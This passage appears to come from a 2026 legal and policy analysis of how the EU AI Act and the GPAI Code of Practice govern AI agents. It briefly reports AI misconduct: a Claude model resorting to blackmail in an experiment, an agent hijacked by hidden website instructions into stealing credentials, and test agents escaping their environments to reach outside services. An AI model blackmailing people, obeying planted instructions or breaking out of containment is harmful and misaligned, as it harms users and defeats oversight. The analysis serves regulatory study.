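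The Chapter III duties on risk management, logging and oversight now apply to the firm. Risk management must include testing (Article 9), and the instructions must explain the system's limitations (Article 13). Under Article 14, people must be able to override the agent's output and stop the agent safely, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. After the sale, the firm must monitor the agent's performance and, where relevant, its interactions with other AI systems (Article 72). Article 25(4) helps the firm by requiring a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access the firm needs.

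The bank has the same deployer duties as it would for a recruitment agent, and it must suspend the scoring agent if the agent presents a serious risk. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, as part of the records that financial law already requires. It must also assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 27 exempts most private companies from this assessment but requires it for credit scoring. *Agentic AI* (Warthon, 2026), a presentation that draws on the report, also lists the assessment among the deployer's duties, with a template from the AI Office. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the agent's role in the decision.

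Several of the report's proposals would remain optional even then. Chapter III does not specifically require cryptographic identifiers, filters that check whole sequences of actions, or credentials that expire. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not require a person to approve each loan decision. The law sets the results a firm must achieve and lets it choose how to achieve them, and the report mostly suggests ways to do so.

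The firm might try to keep the bill-paying part outside Chapter III by calling it a separate component. According to Nugteren, the draft guidelines on high-risk classification prevent this where components combine to influence a high-risk decision, and they expressly include agents whose linked actions serve such a purpose. If the bill-paying component supplies the data for the score, the whole agent is probably high-risk. Two separate products that share no data would probably count as two systems, and the bill-paying product could stay outside Chapter III even though it is the one that can move money.

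### The model provider's share under the Code of Practice

In July 2025, a month after the report came out, independent experts completed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties it covers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter therefore does little for agents built on smaller models.

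The Code's commitments on risk assessment come close to what Oueslati and Staes-Polet wanted. Signatories recognise that they should consider the software into which they can reasonably foresee others integrating their model. They commit to identify systemic risks, develop scenarios for each, analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable before release. Warthon notes that evaluations must also match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. A provider that expects banks to connect its model to payment systems should test it with similar tools attached. However, these commitments concern systemic risk, so the firm is left to deal with the forged invoice unless the same weakness could cause large-scale harm.

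The Code also lists colluding and failing to coordinate with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. Nugteren points out that tests of one model cannot detect behaviour that appears only when several models interact. The evidence cited is an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either alone. The experiment shows that separate safety tests can miss what a combination of models makes possible. It does not show that agents collude on their own, because it studied deliberate misuse by a person who combined the two models.

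For mitigation, the European Commission points to Measure 5.1 of the Code, which mentions techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identifiers and incident monitoring tools. Signatories may choose from these examples. Gardhouse and Oueslati observe in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code gives no guidance on mitigating risks between agents.

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to keep monitoring a model after release. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that this can include analysing how people use the model, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Such analysis serves a different purpose from the monitoring in the report. A model provider looking for systemic risk might notice that agents at many banks had started making strange transfers. It would probably not stop one transfer at one bank, and it might see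 nothing if the bank ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers.

The report differs most from the Code of Practice on the infrastructure that model providers should build for other companies. Under the Code, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with companies that build on their models, and the Transparency chapter requires them to give those companies documentation on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, but it assigns these only within the model provider. Measure 5.1 mentions offering safety tools to other companies only as an example. A signatory can therefore follow the Code without building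 the shutdown mechanisms, checkpoints and permission systems that the report expects system providers to adapt, and a small firm may have to build them itself.

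## Where critics find gaps, and the first enforcement test

Most critics accept that the Act covers agents but doubt that its rules fit them. *Regulating AI Agents*, which first appeared in March 2026, makes this case in the most detail, and Oueslati is one of its three authors. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the law's assumptions that a product has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the value chain has a settled role. A credit-scoring model that does one job with fixed kinds of data largely meets these assumptions, but an agent may not, because its user can give it new tools and tasks a week after buying it.

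### Performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and some agents do tasks that have none. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. Consistency adds little, since testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour under changing conditions, suits agents better, but Article 15 mainly points to backups and fail-safes against technical faults. Claude resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment without any such fault.

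The criticism of accuracy applies better to housing than to many commercial tasks. The provider of a payment agent, for example, can count how many payments reached the right account. Article 9 requires continuous risk management, but only for risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which excludes many of the risks that emerge when real people use an agent. Deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, but their duties on performance are mostly to monitor the agent and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues view the model provider's duties under the Code of Practice more favorably, but they find the Code's safeguards more useful against a single harmful request than against an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy.

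People can use their own agents to do harm or hijack someone else's. A group probably sponsored by the Chinese state reportedly used Claude-based agents for cyber-espionage. In 2025, instructions hidden in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist hijacking and lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the list covers tampering at particular points but misses plans made up of harmless-looking steps. However, the list is open-ended, and hidden instructions fit its description of deceptive inputs reasonably well. The objection is stronger when people misuse their own agents, because the Act requires little of deployers beyond following the instructions for use.

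The privacy concern is that agents carry information from one setting into another. An assistant booking a medical appointment may need to share the user's medical history but should not mention the user's debts. Article 10 governs the data providers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system, but an agent collects much of its sensitive data later, as it works. Article 26(9) connects the Act to deployers' impact assessments under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but these work best when deployers can say in advance what data the system will process. The GDPR still limits the purposes for which deployers may use personal data and requires a new review when the risks change. The gap is therefore mostly in the support the AI Act adds to data protection law.

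Gardhouse and colleagues raise two problems of equity. The first is that agents may mainly benefit people with the money and skill to use them, and the Act's provisions on equal access are largely voluntary. A law modelled on product safety seems unlikely to do much about this. The second is that agents may treat people unfairly, and this criticism is stronger. The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 does not apply to a private company that uses an agent to hire staff. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, on the assumption that they will run a test and then delete the data, but an agent whose behaviour changes needs repeated tests. Deployers that are required to do a rights assessment must update it when relevant elements change. The AI Office is consulting on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026),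 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The most serious objection concerns human oversight. Article 14 relies on a person who can understand a system and intervene in time. Agents can hand tasks to other agents and work faster than anyone can follow, and their written reasoning may not reflect what drives their behaviour. An automatic shutdown helps only if somebody has specified the right trigger in advance. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's autonomy, so a regulator could demand stricter oversight for an agent than for a scoring model. But it includes no guidance on how a person should supervise hundreds of actions a minute.

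### From the 2025 report to the 2026 article

Oueslati already had doubts in 2025, when "Ahead of the Curve" concluded that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" and left several classification questions open. The 2026 article keeps that paper's account of how the Act applies to agents but extends the doubts to the rules themselves.

Gardhouse and colleagues differ from the report mainly on the remedy. In 2025, Oueslati and Staes-Polet addressed the problem of many hands by giving each company a share of the safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues now argue that the Act doesn't solve the problem, because it connects those shares by having one provider disclose information to the next. A model provider can say that its model performs well on many tasks and add a few general caveats, and the downstream firm has few means of demanding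 more. They also doubt that rules built around separate models and systems can deal with risks that arise in use, or that occasional checks show regulators enough of what agents do. They conclude that policymakers need to change course soon.

Some of that change would not require a new law. Harmonised standards could define robustness or oversight for agents, and the AI Office could publish guidance. Neither was far along in early 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April 2026 paper by Nannini and co-authors, only the draft standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry by January. Six others, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight, were still confidential working drafts. The standards bodies were aiming for late 2026 and planned to publish the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote.

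The draft on risk management addresses agents by requiring providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. But Nannini and co-authors found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents, and the cybersecurity draft they examined was written too early to reflect the most detailed surveys of attacks on agents. The Commission's later draft guidelines on high-risk systems and transparency mention agents, and on 16 November the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible topic for its own work, as Uuk reports.

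### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and co-authors are stricter than Gardhouse and colleagues about high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They argue that such agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

A provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, but the system can change afterwards. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a modification requires a new assessment. Suppose a recruitment agent stores which candidates managers rejected and adjusts its rankings. After six months it might rank people with career breaks lower, although nobody retrained it or changed its code. If the provider cannot tell when or why this happened, it cannot show whether the agent is still the system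 it assessed.

The best reply is that the Act allows for adaptation. Article 3(1) includes systems that adapt after deployment, and under Article 43(4) changes that a provider defined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The provider could keep the model version fixed, log every change to the agent's memory, rerun the same test applications each month and suspend the agent if its rankings move outside a set range. These steps would make most drift traceable, though they would somewhat limit the agent's ability to learn. It would then be reasonable to keep agents whose drift still can't be traced off the market, since an employer should not use a hiring system whose changes nobody can follow.

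The reply is weaker when the provider does not control the underlying model, because an update by the model's developer may suddenly change the agent's behaviour. A log can also show that a memory changed without showing why the ranking changed. For such agents, Nannini and co-authors' conclusion probably holds until better testing methods exist.

### Groups of agents and harm between them

Hacker and Holweg argued in April 2026 that oversight should move to the layer that coordinates several agents. In hiring, for example, one agent might search for candidates, another score their CVs and a third arrange interviews, while a coordinating program assigns the work. Someone reviewing only the scoring agent might not notice that the search agent had already left out most older candidates. A reviewer at the coordinating program could compare the candidates found with those invited.

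This may not require an amendment. If one firm supplies all the agents and the program that coordinates them, the whole product can count as a single AI system under the draft high-risk guidelines, and Article 14 lets the firm put its controls where they work best. Coordination doesn't guarantee good results, though. The version of Anthropic's vending machine agent that gave away a PlayStation already had a second AI agent acting as its "CEO". A coordinator can share the weaknesses of the agents it manages, so the argument better supports placing human reviewers at that level than adding another AI.

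Agents from different providers may have no coordinator. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense, though each algorithm may have worked as its maker intended.

Some provisions do address interactions between systems. Article 15(4) requires systems to be resilient to errors that arise when they interact with other systems, and Article 3(13) includes interaction with other AI systems in its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues think the robustness requirement could therefore extend to settings with several agents.

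These provisions, like the Code's reference to collusion, require each provider to examine only its own product, so nobody has to examine the combined result. The high-risk rules also would not apply to the petrol stations, because setting fuel prices is not an Annex III use. Competition law might apply, but it normally requires an agreement or other coordination between companies, which is hard to prove when each company only bought a pricing tool. The existing text addresses this objection less well than the others.

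### The information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The incidents became the first test of how far the AI Office can use its new powers over agents.

On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent a first, general round of formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models. Providers whose models pose systemic risk also received questions on Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that the questions covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models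 run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information about the incidents from both companies. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

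The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. This is relevant to the doubts about oversight because a provider that cannot monitor its own model would struggle to help a bank supervise an agent built on it.

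Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December.

### Whether the Act reaches internal testing

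The Commission maintains that it has the powers it needs. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" on 11 September and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission also told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

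Several lawyers doubt this. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The lawyers rely mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they go on the market. Article 3(3) also supports their view, because it defines a provider partly by the act of placing a model on the market or a system into use.

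The Commission can answer with Article 55(1)(b), which names a model's development as a source of systemic risk. That wording is not decisive, because a flaw introduced in training can cause harm years after release. The word "development" would therefore have a purpose even if the duty began only when the model went on sale. Two other passages help the Commission more. Under Article 52, a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen well before release, but this is only a duty to notify. Under Recital 115, providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as by its use, but a recital cannot override an exclusion in the binding text.

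The Article 2(8) exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that enters another company's systems is certainly outside the laboratory. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which a provider runs outside a laboratory to gather data and check compliance. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The wording could therefore produce an odd result, in which the Act covers a planned trial with safeguards but not an uncontrolled escape.

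Much therefore depends on which model was involved and what happened to it afterwards. If the model was already on the EU market, the exclusion does not cover further tests of it. If the company released it later, the AI Office could argue that the problems in testing show the risk assessment for the release was inadequate. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg something similar, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion is hardest to get around if the model never reaches the market, and in that case the power to withdraw or recall it would also achieve nothing.

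Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a related weakness even for released models, because a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He would rather know which powers can prevent the next incident. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their commitments under the Code of Practice, which both have signed. These include reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. He also raises the possibility of requiring limits on internet access until the companies solve the safety problems.

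According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on an earlier incident, in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If so, the Commission must believe that at least some of the Act applies to incidents in testing. No court has yet considered whether this is correct.

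### The AI Office's capacity

Even where its powers are clear, the AI Office needs enough staff to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the Code's drafters were right that 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, that is roughly two to seven people per company. This might be enough to read companies' documents and question their answers. Testing agents independently takes much longer, because evaluators have to build realistic environments, watch long sequences of actions and repeat the tests with different tools.

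Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. According to Mätzler, the office has since gained a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The channel for these companies could ease the problem of many hands.

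The Future Society joined the calls for stronger enforcement in an open letter with CeSIA and Pour Demain. It urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the Act's full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, the letter also argues that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in evaluations.
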